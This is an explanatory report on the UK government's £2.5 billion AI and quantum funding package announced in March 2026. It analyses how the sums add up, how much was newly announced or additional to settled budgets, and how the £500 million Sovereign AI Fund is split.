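# The UK's £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technology, announced in March 2026: what it contains, how much is new and who gets it

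## The announcement of 17 March 2026 and the terms needed to read it

On 17 March 2026 the British government announced £2.5 billion of public money for artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), and Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, presented it together. A Sovereign AI Fund to back British AI companies gets £500 million. Up to £2 billion is for quantum computers, sensors and networks, and up to half of that is for buying large quantum computers. Both ministers lost their posts in a reshuffle in July 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*). The new prime minister also merged Kendall's department into the business ministry (Civil Service World, 2026, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*).

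Reeves and Kendall made the announcement at the National Quantum Computing Centre (NQCC) in Oxfordshire, which hosts and tests quantum computers, and their departments each published a press release. Later that day Reeves gave the Mais Lecture, a City of London address on economic policy, first given in 1978 and named after a former Lord Mayor. Bayes Business School's *Mais Lecture Series* describes the lecture as annual, although its list of speakers skips some years. It counts Reeves as the first person to give the lecture twice. She named three "big choices" for growth: the regions, AI and innovation, and closer ties with the European Union. On AI, she wanted Britain to have the fastest adoption in the G7 group of large advanced economies, which can't be tested without a measure of adoption.

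Only one of these three texts gives the £2.5 billion total: *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, the release from HM Treasury, the finance ministry. The release from Kendall's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*, covers only the quantum money. In *Mais Lecture 2026*, Reeves (2026) mentioned £500 million for AI businesses and "up to £1 billion of quantum computers" but gave no total. The only £2.5 billion in her published text is for East-West Rail, a railway between Oxford and Cambridge.

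News and industry coverage still used the £2.5 billion total. Nation.Cymru's *Reeves to pledge ‘fastest AI adoption in G7’* (2026) reported it as a coming funding announcement the day before the lecture. *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais lecture*, from the technology trade body techUK, described "a new £2.5 billion investment". Hale (2026), in the Resolution Foundation think tank's response, *Growth Mais-day*, instead found the most eye-catching new commitments in the passages on devolution and city regions.

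### From a minister's statement to a payment

People use the word "funding" for British public money at any of four stages. Money is announced when a minister names a sum, allocated when a department or public body puts it in a budget, contracted when that body signs an agreement promising it to a particular recipient, and spent when the body pays it out.

All four depend on the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets the most that each department may spend over several years. The UK government's *What is a Spending Review?* distinguishes resource budgets, which pay for day-to-day costs such as nurses' pay and medicines, from capital budgets, which pay for investment such as roads and hospitals. The current review, HM Treasury's *Spending Review June 2025* (2025), covers day-to-day spending until 2028-29 and capital until 2029-30. DSIT counts research and development as capital, according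 to the memorandum to its Main Estimate, the department's yearly request to Parliament for money (DSIT, 2026). The Treasury had therefore settled the budgets for most spending of this kind nine months before Reeves and Kendall made their announcement.

Those limits can still change, but a press release does not change them. According to *The government’s planning and performance framework*, the Chancellor sometimes adjusts a department's limit at a Budget, the government's main statement on tax and spending, and Parliament approves the limits for each financial year, first in the Main Estimates and then in Supplementary Estimates published in February.

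Once a department has its total, its Secretary of State divides the research part among several bodies. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, receives the largest share. UKRI advises on how to split its own budget, but the Secretary of State decides, and the department then sends a delegation letter with the conditions. In UKRI's current guidance, that department is already DSIT's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Within UKRI, the research councils mainly fund research, while Innovate UK funds companies. Innovate UK's core budget is separate from theirs, according to UKRI's *how we’re funded and how we allocate our funding*.

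DSIT's research and development plans to 2029-30 (DSIT, 2025) put the department's research budget at £58.5 billion over the four years from 2026-27, and DSIT expected UKRI to deliver £38.6 billion of that. The £2.5 billion package is equivalent to a little over 4 per cent of the four-year budget, though its funds do not all run over the same years. DSIT told readers to treat its figures as a guide. It planned to move some money between years, reassign what a programme failed to use, and "deprioritise" investments that were not delivering. A published budget is therefore a firmer commitment than a speech, but it does not yet give anyone outside government a claim on the money.

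That claim comes with a contract or grant agreement, which officials can sign only after several approvals. DSIT (2026) listed them in its accounting officer system statement, which explains who answers to Parliament for the department's money. Officials write a business case. A grant worth more than £10 million over its lifetime goes before an assurance board, and one above £40 million also needs approval from the department's Investment Committee. The Treasury must approve projects with £300 million or more of capital spending, and anything "novel, contentious, or repercussive" at any price. A programme to buy up to £1 billion of quantum computers that companies have yet to develop is far above the £300 million threshold and almost certainly counts as novel.

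Recipients usually also have to compete for the money. UKRI typically awards it through funding calls judged by independent experts, and procurement rules require DSIT to hold a competition wherever possible. Ministers therefore often cannot say who will get the money when they announce it.

A company that has signed for a £5 million award may not have received any of it yet. DSIT's award letters set out what a recipient can claim for and the evidence it must send. The department reports what it spent in its audited annual accounts, which it aims to lay before Parliament by the summer recess. *Do you forecast departmental spending (DELs)?* explains that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster, has to predict how much departments will spend relative to their limits, because the difference can be large. UKRI must finish each year within 1 per cent of its budget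 without going over, and it faces limits on moving money from one year to the next, so a programme that starts late cannot count on keeping all its money.

### "Up to", newly announced and additional

On 17 March, DSIT described the quantum programme as worth "up to" £2 billion, while the Treasury called it "A record £2 billion". "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so the government could spend £1.2 billion and still keep to DSIT's wording. The £2.5 billion total relies on the Treasury's wording. "Up to £2.5 billion" would have been accurate, because the total adds a maximum of £2 billion to a commitment of £500 million.

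In its own notes to editors, DSIT shortened "up to £1 billion" for buying quantum computers to "the £1 billion". By lunchtime, MLex's summary for subscribers, *UK will ‘win AI adoption race,’ finance minister Reeves will say* (2026), had also dropped "up to", stating that the UK "will also spend £1 billion" on the machines.

"New" money can be newly announced, meaning the public had not heard of it before, or additional, meaning it raises a department's budget above what the Treasury had already settled. A sum can easily be newly announced without being additional.

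Suppose a department has a settled research budget of £100 million, and its minister announces £40 million for robotics. Of this, £10 million comes from the existing budget, and ministers had already promised it in a speech last year. Another £20 million also comes from the existing budget, but the department had never said publicly what it was for. The Treasury adds the remaining £10 million, which raises the department's budget to £110 million. The newly announced money is therefore £30 million, of which £10 million is additional. If the minister had said "up to £40 million", the department would not break the promise by signing contracts for only £25 million.

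The £20 million in the middle would benefit a robotics company, but it leaves other research in the same department with £20 million less. Whether the money is new or reallocated hardly matters to the company, but it determines whether the country is investing more.

Ministers' wording does little to show which meaning applies. In its release, the UK government called the £2.5 billion a "boost" and a "new investment", and described two smaller quantum sums as "extra" and "further". All four terms fit either meaning. In her lecture, Reeves called a £2.3 billion fund for city regions "additional", but she did not use that word for AI or quantum computing.

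In a budget memorandum to Parliament on 27 May 2026, ten weeks after the announcement, DSIT said the Treasury had given it no additional funding since the 2025 settlement. Its capital budget for 2026-27 was £15.2 billion, £38.9 million lower than the Spending Review figure. The March announcement therefore did not raise DSIT's overall capital budget for that year. The memorandum requested money for 2026-27 only, so it does not show whether the announcement raised budgets in later years.

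### What quantum technology is

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, which can hold a weighted combination of 0 and 1 until they are measured. By manipulating those weights, a quantum computer can in principle solve certain problems that would take an ordinary computer far too long, such as simulating molecules and breaking some kinds of encryption. Slight disturbances to the qubits spoil the calculation, so large machines need error correction. Quantum sensing uses this sensitivity to disturbance to measure magnetic fields, gravity, motion or time very precisely. In its quantum release, the UK government gave the example of wearable brain scanners for people with epilepsy, which researchers at University College London are exploring. Quantum networking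 sends quantum states from place to place, usually as particles of light, to link quantum devices or to share encryption keys in a way that reveals eavesdropping.

The Treasury and DSIT both described quantum computers misleadingly. The Treasury said a quantum system can explore "dozens of potential answers at once", while DSIT said "thousands" on the same morning. Neither number measures anything. A set of qubits can hold a combination of every possible string of 0s and 1s. For the 100-qubit machine that the company Infleqtion has delivered to the NQCC, that is 2<sup>100</sup> strings, or roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. But a measurement yields only one of them, and if all the strings have equal weight, the result is no better than a random guess.

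A quantum algorithm changes the weights before the measurement. The weights behave like waves, so they can reinforce or cancel one another. The algorithm's steps make the wrong answers largely cancel and the right ones build up, so that the final measurement probably gives a right one. Researchers know how to arrange this only for some problems, and the gain varies a great deal. To find one entry in an unsorted list of a million, an ordinary computer has to check about 500,000 on average, while the quantum method that Lov Grover published in 1996 takes about 800 steps. The advantage over the best known ordinary methods is far greater for finding the factors of very large numbers, a problem that much of today's encryption relies on. There is no advantage for word processing or keeping accounts. The benefit to the country of a large quantum computer will therefore depend on which problems people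 use it for.

### Questions to put to a total

Anyone who meets a figure like £2.5 billion in a government announcement can ask:

- Do the separate lines add up to the total, and has anyone counted the same money in two of them?
- Which of the sums had ministers announced before?
- Did the Treasury raise the department's budget, or will the money come out of a budget it had already set?
- Which figures have "up to" in front of them, and over how many years do they run?
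- Which body holds each pot, and how will it choose the recipients?
- How much has that body allocated, contracted and spent so far?

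## How the £2.5 billion adds up

The £2.5 billion consists of £500 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, up to £1 billion for buying large quantum computers after 2030, and a little over £1 billion for other quantum work in the four years from April 2026. None of the three press releases on 17 March, from the Treasury, DSIT and UKRI, set out this full breakdown. UKRI's *UK leads the world into the quantum age* covered some of the research money that UKRI will distribute. The written statement to Parliament that day was less detailed than the press releases, giving "up to £2 billion" for quantum technologies with no breakdown (Kendall, 2026).

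The table compares the sums in the Treasury, DSIT and UKRI releases, and how each body described them. A dash means that the release does not give that sum.

| Line | Treasury | DSIT | UKRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package | "£2.5 billion" | – | – |
| Sovereign AI Fund | "£500 million" | – | – |
| All quantum money | "A record £2 billion" | "up to £2 billion" | "a wider £2 billion" |
| Buying quantum computers | "up to £1 billion" | "the £1 billion" | – |
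| Other quantum work over four years | – | "Over £1 billion" | – |
| Quantum computing | – | "over £500 million" | – |
| Sensing and navigation, with skills and infrastructure | – | "over £400 million" | – |
| Networking | "dedicated" £125 million | "dedicated" £125 million | – |
| Sensing and navigation | "dedicated" £205 million (sensing only) | "dedicated" £205 million | – |
| Infrastructure | – | "an additional £90 million" | – |
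| Skills and commercialisation | – | "£20 million" | – |
| Research hubs | "An extra £13.8 million" | "an extra £13.8 million" | "An additional £13.8 million" |
| Commercialisation skills centre | "A further £12 million" | – | "A further £12 million" |
| Testing by the NQCC and the Quantum Software Lab | – | "fresh support" for the Lab, no sum | "£20 million" |

The Treasury release does not account for all of the £2 billion. Besides the purchase, it lists four quantum sums totalling £356 million, which leaves more than £600 million unexplained. UKRI's three sums, which it described as "initial" investments, total £45.8 million.

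The two amounts, "over £1 billion" and "up to £1 billion", could add up to slightly more than the stated total of "up to £2 billion", which is probably a rounded figure.

### What is inside the four-year pot

DSIT listed seven sums under its "over £1 billion" for the next four years. They add up to about £1,354 million, which would bring the quantum total to £2.35 billion and the package to £2.85 billion. Some of the sums must therefore be included in others.

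DSIT did not say which, but its wording gives a good indication. The "over £400 million" is for sensing and navigation "and the skills and infrastructure needed" to bring them to market. Further down, DSIT listed £205 million for sensing and navigation, £90 million for infrastructure and £20 million for skills and commercialisation. These look like parts of the £400 million. That leaves three separate lines, for computing, for sensing with its skills and infrastructure, and for networking:

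£500 million + £400 million + £125 million = £1,025 million

This is an inference from the wording and the arithmetic. It is weaker because the £205 million, £90 million and £20 million add up to only £315 million, which leaves at least £85 million of the £400 million with no stated purpose.

Networking could instead be inside the £400 million. DSIT put the £125 million for networking and the £205 million for sensing in the same bullet point. Adding the £90 million and £20 million brings the total to £440 million, which also fits "over £400 million" and leaves nothing unexplained. But DSIT did not mention networking when it described the £400 million. Computing would also then have to receive more than £560 million for the pot to exceed £1 billion, and a press office would more naturally call that "over £550 million" than "over £500 million".

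The closest thing to an official check is a set of tables in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, which show £1,013 million for quantum technologies from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Of this, £426 million is for government and social priorities and £588 million is for supporting innovative companies (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). This appears to be the same money as DSIT's "over £1 billion". WiredGov's *UK Government announces up to £2 billion for quantum technologies* (2026), a techUK summary carried by the news service on the day of the announcement, traced the four-year sum to UKRI's allocation, published in December 2025. In June, the government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), a one-year progress update, also put UKRI's quantum funding to 2029-30 at "over £1 billion", with "up to a further £1 billion" for the purchase.

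UKRI's figure settles the size of the pot, so the seven lines cannot all be added together. The "additional" £90 million is also unlikely to come on top of the £400 million, since that would take the pot well above £1,100 million. The figure does not show where networking belongs, because UKRI divided the money by purpose, not by technology. The June update has no breakdown by technology either.

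If networking is outside the £400 million, the lines add up to at least £12 million more than UKRI's total, but if it is inside, they match the total when computing receives about £573 million. The £12 million gap is too small to show which is right, because UKRI warned that the values could change as it finalised its plans, and DSIT may be holding some of the money itself. A procurement notice on the government's tender website, Find a Tender (2025), lists DSIT as the buyer for a programme to test and evaluate quantum products from April 2026 to March 2030. Either way, the pot is only slightly larger than £1 billion, but it is uncertain whether computing gets a little over £500 million or closer to £570 million.

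Two other statements support parts of this. In *Quantum Technology*, a written answer to Parliament in April, the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) counted the £125 million for networking as part of the four-year £1 billion. In *How the UK is backing quantum*, techUK (2025) wrote that the "over £500 million" for computing covers the same four years, 2026-27 to 2029-30.

### Sums that are easy to count twice

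The £2.5 billion is the sum of the £500 million AI fund and the £2 billion for quantum. Under "The record package for AI and quantum includes", the Treasury listed these in separate bullet points alongside £13.8 million for the research hubs and £12 million for the skills centre. Adding all four gives £2,525.8 million, which still rounds to £2.5 billion but counts the two smaller sums twice. UKRI presented both as part of the £2 billion package, and DSIT listed the hubs' £13.8 million within its four-year £1 billion.

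A trade press article, Quantum Computing Report's *UK Government Commits £2 Billion ($2.67 Billion USD) to National Quantum Scaling*, contains a bigger error of the same kind. It divides the four-year £1 billion into £500 million, £400 million, £125 million and £205 million. These add up to £1,230 million, probably because the £205 million for sensing is already included in the £400 million.

Different pots of the same size can also cause confusion. Three separate sums of £20 million are in circulation:

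- DSIT's £20 million for skills and commercialisation programmes.
- UKRI's £20 million for testing quantum computers, which it said would back both the NQCC and the Quantum Software Lab, a research group at the University of Edinburgh. University of Edinburgh's *Quantum computing research turbocharged by funding boost* describes a £20 million government investment in the Lab alone, for a four-year programme. This is probably the same money, so nobody should add the two together.
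- A £20 million UKRI competition for commercial quantum networking, which opened on 14 April. Narayan said that it comes out of the £125 million for networking.

The skills centre's £12 million may well be part of DSIT's £20 million for skills and commercialisation, since the purposes match, but neither body has said so. The centre's funding is separate from the £12 million that ministers promised in June for work on quantum algorithms.

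The NQCC's article on the announcement, *The UK has thrown down the gauntlet on quantum*, lists three separate sums of £1 billion: one invested since 2014, another to be invested over the coming four years, and a future £1 billion for buying machines. Only the last two are part of the package.

The "over £500 million" for quantum computing is part of the £670 million the government promised in June 2025, so adding the £670 million to the March figures would count the £500 million twice. According to techUK's *Ambitious quantum computing mission officially funded as part of the Industrial Strategy*, the government's commitment to the NQCC runs to 2037, which probably explains most of the difference between the two figures.

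### Shares of the total and the years they cover

| Pot | Amount | Share of £2.5 billion | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | 20% | From April 2026; no end date in the March releases |
| Quantum research, companies, skills and facilities | Just over £1 billion | 40% | April 2026 to March 2030 |
| Buying large quantum computers | Up to £1 billion | 40% | After 2030 |

Four-fifths of the package is for quantum technology, although the Treasury put AI first in its headline. Quantum computing accounts for about 60 per cent of the package, if the purchase reaches its maximum and the four-year computing line is £500 million. Sensing and navigation get about 8 per cent, networking gets 5 per cent, and the extra money for the five research hubs is about 0.5 per cent.

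These shares do not show how much the government spends on each technology. The package appears to include all of UKRI's quantum allocation, but none of the three releases lists UKRI's AI allocation, which is £1,584 million over the same four years. Public spending on AI is therefore much larger than the £500 million in the package.

The purchase budget of up to £1 billion is the only pot stated as a maximum, and the only one that falls entirely outside the current Spending Review. *Funding competition Contracts for Innovation*, the UK government's call for companies to apply for the first ProQure contracts, gives the timing of the purchase as "beyond 2030". The first contracts are separate from the purchase and pay for building and testing prototypes. Innovate UK planned up to ten, worth up to £14 million each including VAT, to run between October 2026 and September 2028. Their maximum total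 of £140 million presumably comes out of the four-year money for computing; if it came out of the £1 billion instead, less would be left to buy machines.

It is tempting to turn the total into an annual figure. Dividing £2.5 billion by four gives £625 million a year, and dividing the £2 billion for quantum by four gives £500 million. Neither describes any real year, because the purchase money is not due in those four years at all. Adding the two quantum lines in UKRI's budget gives the planned amounts:

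| Year | UKRI's quantum allocation |
|---|---|
| 2026-27 | £169 million |
| 2027-28 | £249 million |
| 2028-29 | £297 million |
| 2029-30 | £298 million |

The first year's allocation is about a third of the £500 million that an even split would give, and almost 60 per cent of the money comes in the last two years. Even the four-year pot's average of about £253 million a year is one and a half times what UKRI planned for 2026-27.

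A longer period does not solve the problem. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government fund that invests in technology companies, described the quantum money as up to £2 billion "over the next decade" in its response to the announcement, *NSSIF Welcomes DSIT's £2bn Commitment*. That is at most £200 million a year, less than UKRI plans to spend in each of the last three years of its budget. The only quantum money in the package after March 2030 is for buying the machines, and the government has not said in which years it would pay for them. An annual figure for the Sovereign AI Fund would also need an end date.

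Ministers have blurred the distinction between the two pots of quantum funding. In the House of Commons that week, Kendall said that the plan to buy large quantum computers was "backed by £2 billion of funding" (Westminster Brief, *UK Research and Innovation*). She left out "up to" and applied the whole quantum sum to a purchase worth at most half of it. In another written answer, *Science and Technology*, ten days after the announcement, Narayan (2026) called the purchase a "£1 billion commitment" to procure "a first-of-its-kind, large-scale quantum computer", in the singular.

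In *Lord Vallance speech to London Tech Week* on 9 June, the science minister first called the purchase "a billion pound commitment" and later spoke of "£1.2 billion to procure computers in a future spending review". He did not explain the difference. Adding 20 per cent VAT to £1 billion would give £1.2 billion, but that explanation is a guess, and his department's progress update the next day again said "up to £1 billion". His remark about timing matters more to the total, because if the money depends on a future Spending Review, up to £1 billion of the £2.5 billion was not yet in any department's budget when ministers announced it.

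## How much of the money is new

The day before the announcement, the Treasury told Reuters that the government had already announced £1 billion of the £2 billion for quantum (Schomberg, 2026, *UK’s Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement*). Schomberg also reported that the £500 million AI fund dated from the year before. Together, these earlier commitments make up £1.5 billion of the £2.5 billion. Neither the Treasury nor DSIT mentioned this in its press release the next morning, and DSIT listed the four-year £1 billion among "the investments announced today".

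The money can be new in three senses. It may be newly announced, it may be additional to what was already committed, or it may raise yearly spending above its earlier level. Money can be new in only the third sense if ministers are re-announcing a real increase that was decided earlier.

### The Sovereign AI Fund

The fund dates from June 2025, when HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) gave DSIT more than £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whose 50 recommendations the government had accepted in full. "Up to £500 million" of that was for a new Sovereign AI Unit, which would work with the British Business Bank, the state-owned development bank.

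The wording then changed several times. Later in June, the UK government dropped "up to" and promised £500 million in its sector plan for digital technologies. In November, National Technology News' *Government announces billions worth of AI investment and thousands of new jobs* put the sum at "almost £500 million" and named the venture capitalist James Wise as the unit's chair. The January 2026 progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* went back to "up to £500 million". In March the Treasury again announced £500 million, without "up to", for a fund that would open in April at Wayve, a British self-driving car company.

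The fund fails the first test because the Spending Review set its budget nine months before the March announcement. The Spending Review gave the £500 million as a maximum, so both parts of the £2.5 billion total may be maximums.

It fails the second test too, because the money comes out of the 2025 settlement. The March releases gave no end date, but the settlement's £2 billion for AI covers the four years to March 2030, so an even split would give the fund at most £125 million a year.

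The fund does better on the third test. In its May 2026 budget memorandum, DSIT set aside £49.8 million for Sovereign AI in 2026-27, up from nothing the year before. The figure covers financial transactions, the Treasury's term for loans, guarantees and share purchases, so it may leave out other support the unit gives companies. DSIT's total for such transactions nevertheless fell by £51.5 million in 2026-27, mainly because a £147 million investment in the space sector had ended.

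### Where the four-year quantum money first appeared

The government disclosed the just over £1 billion for quantum research, companies and facilities in two steps. In the Spending Review, the Treasury said only that DSIT's research budget would pay for "new sectoral and technology programmes", with details to follow in the Industrial Strategy, the government's ten-year plan for eight sectors of the economy.

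Those details came on 23 June 2025, when Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor as Technology Secretary, announced £670 million for quantum computing in the UK government's *Tech innovators backed to set up and scale up in Britain*. This included the "over £500 million" for computing that reappeared in the March 2026 package. The announcement did not yet include a figure for sensing or networking. That week, techUK published a guest article that said to expect more on "other aspects of the quantum programme" later in the year.

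The rest emerged on 17 December 2025, when UKRI published its four-year budget, which included £1,013 million for quantum technologies. The Quantum Insider reported the quantum funding at once in *UKRI Maps £38.6 Billion R&D Budget, Commits £1 Billion to Quantum* (2025). The table splits each year's allocation into its two parts.

| Year | Government and social priorities | Innovative companies | Quantum share of UKRI's whole budget |
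|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 | £84 million | £85 million | 1.8% |
| 2027-28 | £98 million | £151 million | 2.6% |
| 2028-29 | £126 million | £171 million | 3.0% |
| 2029-30 | £118 million | £180 million | 3.0% |
| Four years | £426 million | £588 million | 2.6% |

Most of the growth is in support for companies, which more than doubles. Funding for government and social priorities rises by 40 per cent but dips in the last year.

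All of this was public three months before Reeves and Kendall visited the NQCC. In March they added a split by technology. The separate sums for networking, sensing and navigation, infrastructure, and skills and commercialisation do not appear in the June 2025 sector plan's quantum chapter or in UKRI's December tables. A company that makes quantum sensors could now see the sum for sensing and navigation, but the budget that would fund its research had not grown.

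Words such as "extra" and "additional" can describe an increase for a recipient that is paid from an existing budget. The "extra £13.8 million", for example, is an increase for the research hubs. UKRI called it one of its "initial" investments, which is consistent with UKRI starting to hand out money from a budget it already had.

The budget figures confirm that the money was not additional. UKRI's December plan put its research budget for 2026-27 at £9,220 million, and in May DSIT asked Parliament for the same amount. DSIT also repeated the four-year total of £38.6 billion, so there is no sign of an increase in the later years either.

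Quantum technology is getting a larger share of UKRI's budget, at the expense of other fields. UKRI's whole budget rises by about 8 per cent in cash between 2026-27 and 2029-30, while its quantum allocation rises by 76 per cent. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research funding, says UKRI's budget will be broadly flat in the later years after inflation. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* named AI as the biggest winner among the research priorities, with an increase from £143 million to £397 million a year. Over the same period, UKRI's two allocations for life sciences fall from £393 million to £341 million, and its research line for "wider priorities", which include climate adaptation, space and food, falls from £651 million to £510 million.

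### The purchase has no budget yet

The promise to spend up to £1 billion on large quantum computers was newly announced. In June 2025 the government set a goal of having British-based quantum computers that significantly outperform supercomputers by 2035. It put £670 million towards developing and adopting them, but did not mention buying machines in bulk.

It is much harder to say whether the money is additional, because the purchase falls outside the settled budgets. Kendall did not tell Parliament which budget would pay for it, and DSIT did not tell the press. The UK government named no source in the quantum chapter of its June 2026 progress update, and no published answer to a parliamentary question appears to give one. Vallance came closest to an explanation that month, when he said the money would come in a future Spending Review.

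If so, the second test has no answer yet. A future Chancellor could raise the science budget to cover the machines, which would make the money additional, or the Treasury could tell DSIT to pay for them from its existing research funds. DSIT's research budget for 2029-30 is £15.2 billion, so a £1 billion purchase would take up almost 7 per cent of a year's budget of that size, or less each year if the government spread the payments.

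In that second case, the £1 billion would have been newly announced in 2026 but not additional, because the money for the computers would have come from funding that universities and firms in other fields would otherwise have received.

### Whether quantum spending goes up

The result of the third test depends on what the money is compared with. The obvious baseline is the previous year, but that comparison is difficult because UKRI reorganised its budget in 2025 and warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with the old ones, including its past spending on particular sectors.

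DSIT's May memorandum shows the budget of the Office for Quantum, the department's quantum policy team, rising by £223.5 million in 2026-27 from the final 2025-26 figure. DSIT attributed the increase to "increased investment in quantum technology" through a programme to speed up the government's quantum missions. The increase is larger than the £169 million UKRI planned to spend on quantum in 2026-27. DSIT listed the office separately from UKRI but did not explain how the two figures are related.

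Part of the rise may be due to timing. DSIT compared a budget from the start of one year with one from near the end of the previous year, when departments have often already passed money on to other bodies. DSIT gave this as one reason for a similar rise in its life sciences office's budget, though not for quantum. Quantum spending probably rose in 2026-27, but the published figures do not show by how much. Any increase came from the 2025 settlement, since DSIT had received no more money from the Treasury by May.

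In the June 2025 sector plan, the government said it had invested over £1.1 billion in quantum technology since 2014, or roughly £100 million a year. UKRI's average for the four years from April 2026 is about £253 million a year. Inflation accounts for some of the difference, and spending in the most recent years was probably above the £100 million average, but the increase still looks substantial.

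### The £2.5 billion promise of 2023

The increase disappears when the funding is compared with what an earlier government promised. DSIT's *National quantum strategy* (2023), published in March 2023 under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, committed £2.5 billion to quantum research, innovation and skills over ten years. It added another £80 million for the first two years, according to *UK National Quantum Strategy published*, an article from QCS Hub, a university quantum computing group. That £2.5 billion was for quantum technology alone and is separate from the £2.5 billion announced in March 2026, which also includes AI.

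Spread evenly, the 2023 promise comes to £250 million a year, or £1,000 million over four years. UKRI's four-year allocation is £1,013 million, almost exactly what the 2023 strategy would have led people to expect, and slightly less after inflation. This comparison is only a rough guide, since the 2023 government could have planned to spend more in some years than in others.

The comparison also casts doubt on the Treasury's phrase "a record £2 billion". Three years earlier, the Sunak government had promised £500 million more for the same technology, although over a longer period. The Treasury may have meant a record for money in settled budgets, because the 2023 promise ran well beyond the years covered by any Spending Review. But up to half of the 2026 sum is also outside settled budgets.

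Neither department said in March whether the 2026 money replaces the 2023 promise, forms part of it or adds to it. The University of Edinburgh, which receives some of the money, wrote that its share "forms part of" the National Quantum Strategy. This is weak evidence, because the university also said the strategy set out a vision for the UK to be the first country to commit to building and deploying quantum computers at scale, and that wording dates from March 2026.

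The five missions, which set targets for computing, networks, health, navigation and critical infrastructure, are a better guide. The previous government added them to its strategy later in 2023. The current government kept them and, in its June 2026 update, described the "over £1 billion" as money to progress them. The four-year funding therefore looks like a continuation of the 2023 strategy.

The purchase fits less easily. Suppose the £2.5 billion from 2023 has to cover both the four-year pot and a full £1 billion of machines:

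£2,500 million − £1,013 million − £1,000 million = £487 million

That would have to pay for all other quantum work in the remaining six years of the decade, at about £81 million a year, which is less than the average since 2014 and less than a third of what UKRI plans to spend in 2029-30. Either research funding would fall sharply, or at least part of the purchase is additional to the 2023 promise. The second seems more likely, but no minister has said so.

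The third test has the same problem when applied to the purchase. UKRI's quantum allocation reaches £298 million in 2029-30, and there is no research budget after that. Spending £1 billion on computers over the following four years would average £250 million a year. Total quantum spending would rise only if most of the research money continued as well. If the research money stopped, Britain's yearly quantum budget would be smaller than before, even with the purchase included.

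### The case for announcing money twice

Ministers have not published a defence of including old money in a new total, but one can be put together from what they and their supporters said. A Spending Review provides little more than a figure in a table. By March 2026, the AI money had a name, a chairman and a launch date, and the quantum money had been divided by technology, so companies could plan around it. If the government had never mentioned the money again after setting it aside in 2025, many of the intended recipients would not have known about it.

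Repeating a commitment may well also matter to investors deciding whether to back a company for ten years, particularly when ministers are adding to it. In June 2025 the government said that ten years of funding for the NQCC would give researchers "long-term certainty". In March 2026 it argued that the purchase would help companies to "prove there is demand for their services" and to raise more capital. James Palles-Dimmock, chief executive of the quantum computing company Quantum Motion, agreed in the same release that such programmes help British firms to attract investment.

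This argument is reasonable for the purchase, which was the new part, but weaker for the other £1.5 billion. Investors who follow the industry had known about UKRI's £1 billion since December and the AI fund since the previous June, so they learned little from the total. Members of the public were the most likely to think the £2.5 billion was extra money, because they do not read allocation tables.

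The objection to restating sums is mainly to how ministers present them. They could have announced the launch of the fund and the split of the quantum money without calling the total "new". The Treasury evidently knew the difference between new and restated money, because it explained it to Reuters. techUK explained it for the four-year money in one clause of the summary that WiredGov carried on 17 March.

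The government has been clearer about how much of its funding for engineering biology, the design of useful cells and organisms, is new. In its June 2026 update, it put UKRI's investment in the field at £643 million and said this was £263 million more than it had promised in the sector plan a year earlier. It gave no such comparison for quantum. In a letter to a parliamentary committee about the update, DSIT (2026) described the "up to £2 billion" for quantum as "expanding on our sector plan commitments". This is accurate, since the sector plan had only £670 million for quantum computing, but about half a billion pounds of the expansion had already appeared in UKRI's December budget.

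The people DSIT quoted on the day offered little open criticism of the sums. Frances Saunders, who chaired a Royal Academy of Engineering working group on quantum infrastructure, came closest. She welcomed the £90 million for infrastructure but said it would have to be "targeted and sustained to make a material difference". For her purposes, how long the funding lasted mattered more than whether it was new.

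### The result

| Pot | Newly announced in March 2026? | Additional to settled budgets? | Raises yearly spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund, £500 million | No, first announced in June 2025 | No | Yes, from nothing to at least £49.8 million in 2026-27 |
| Four-year quantum money, just over £1 billion | No, first announced in June and December 2025 | No | Yes compared with the average since 2014, hardly at all compared with the 2023 promise |
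| Buying quantum computers, up to £1 billion | Yes | Not before April 2030, and undecided after that | Only if most research funding continues after March 2030 |

About £1 billion of the £2.5 billion, or 40 per cent, was newly announced. On a strict count, this share is a maximum, because the new money is for buying the machines and the government has said only that it will spend "up to" that amount. If it spends £600 million on them, the package shrinks to £2.1 billion and the newly announced share falls to 29 per cent.

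The four quantum sums that ministers first itemised in March, for networking, sensing, infrastructure and skills, total £440 million. They are not counted as new here because they divide up a budget rather than add to it. Including them would raise the share of new money to about 58 per cent.

No one can show that any of the money for the period before April 2030 is additional. DSIT may have paid for some of the March items from outside UKRI's allocation, because the Campaign for Science and Engineering found that the department had left £3.1 billion of its research budget unallocated when it published its plans in October 2025. But that money would not be additional either, since it was part of the Treasury's June 2025 settlement.

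## The £500 million Sovereign AI Fund

The Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in young British AI companies, gives some of them free time on public supercomputers, and pays for research, data and early products. Kendall opened it on 16 April 2026 at Wayve's London headquarters, ten months after the Treasury first set the money aside. Probably less than half of the £500 million is for investing in companies.

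The government appears to have published only one figure for how the fund is split. Its launch release, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, put the research and development offer at £282 million, which leaves £218 million, presumably mostly for shares. DSIT's £49.8 million for the fund's investments in 2026-27 would come to a similar sum, £199 million, if repeated for four years.

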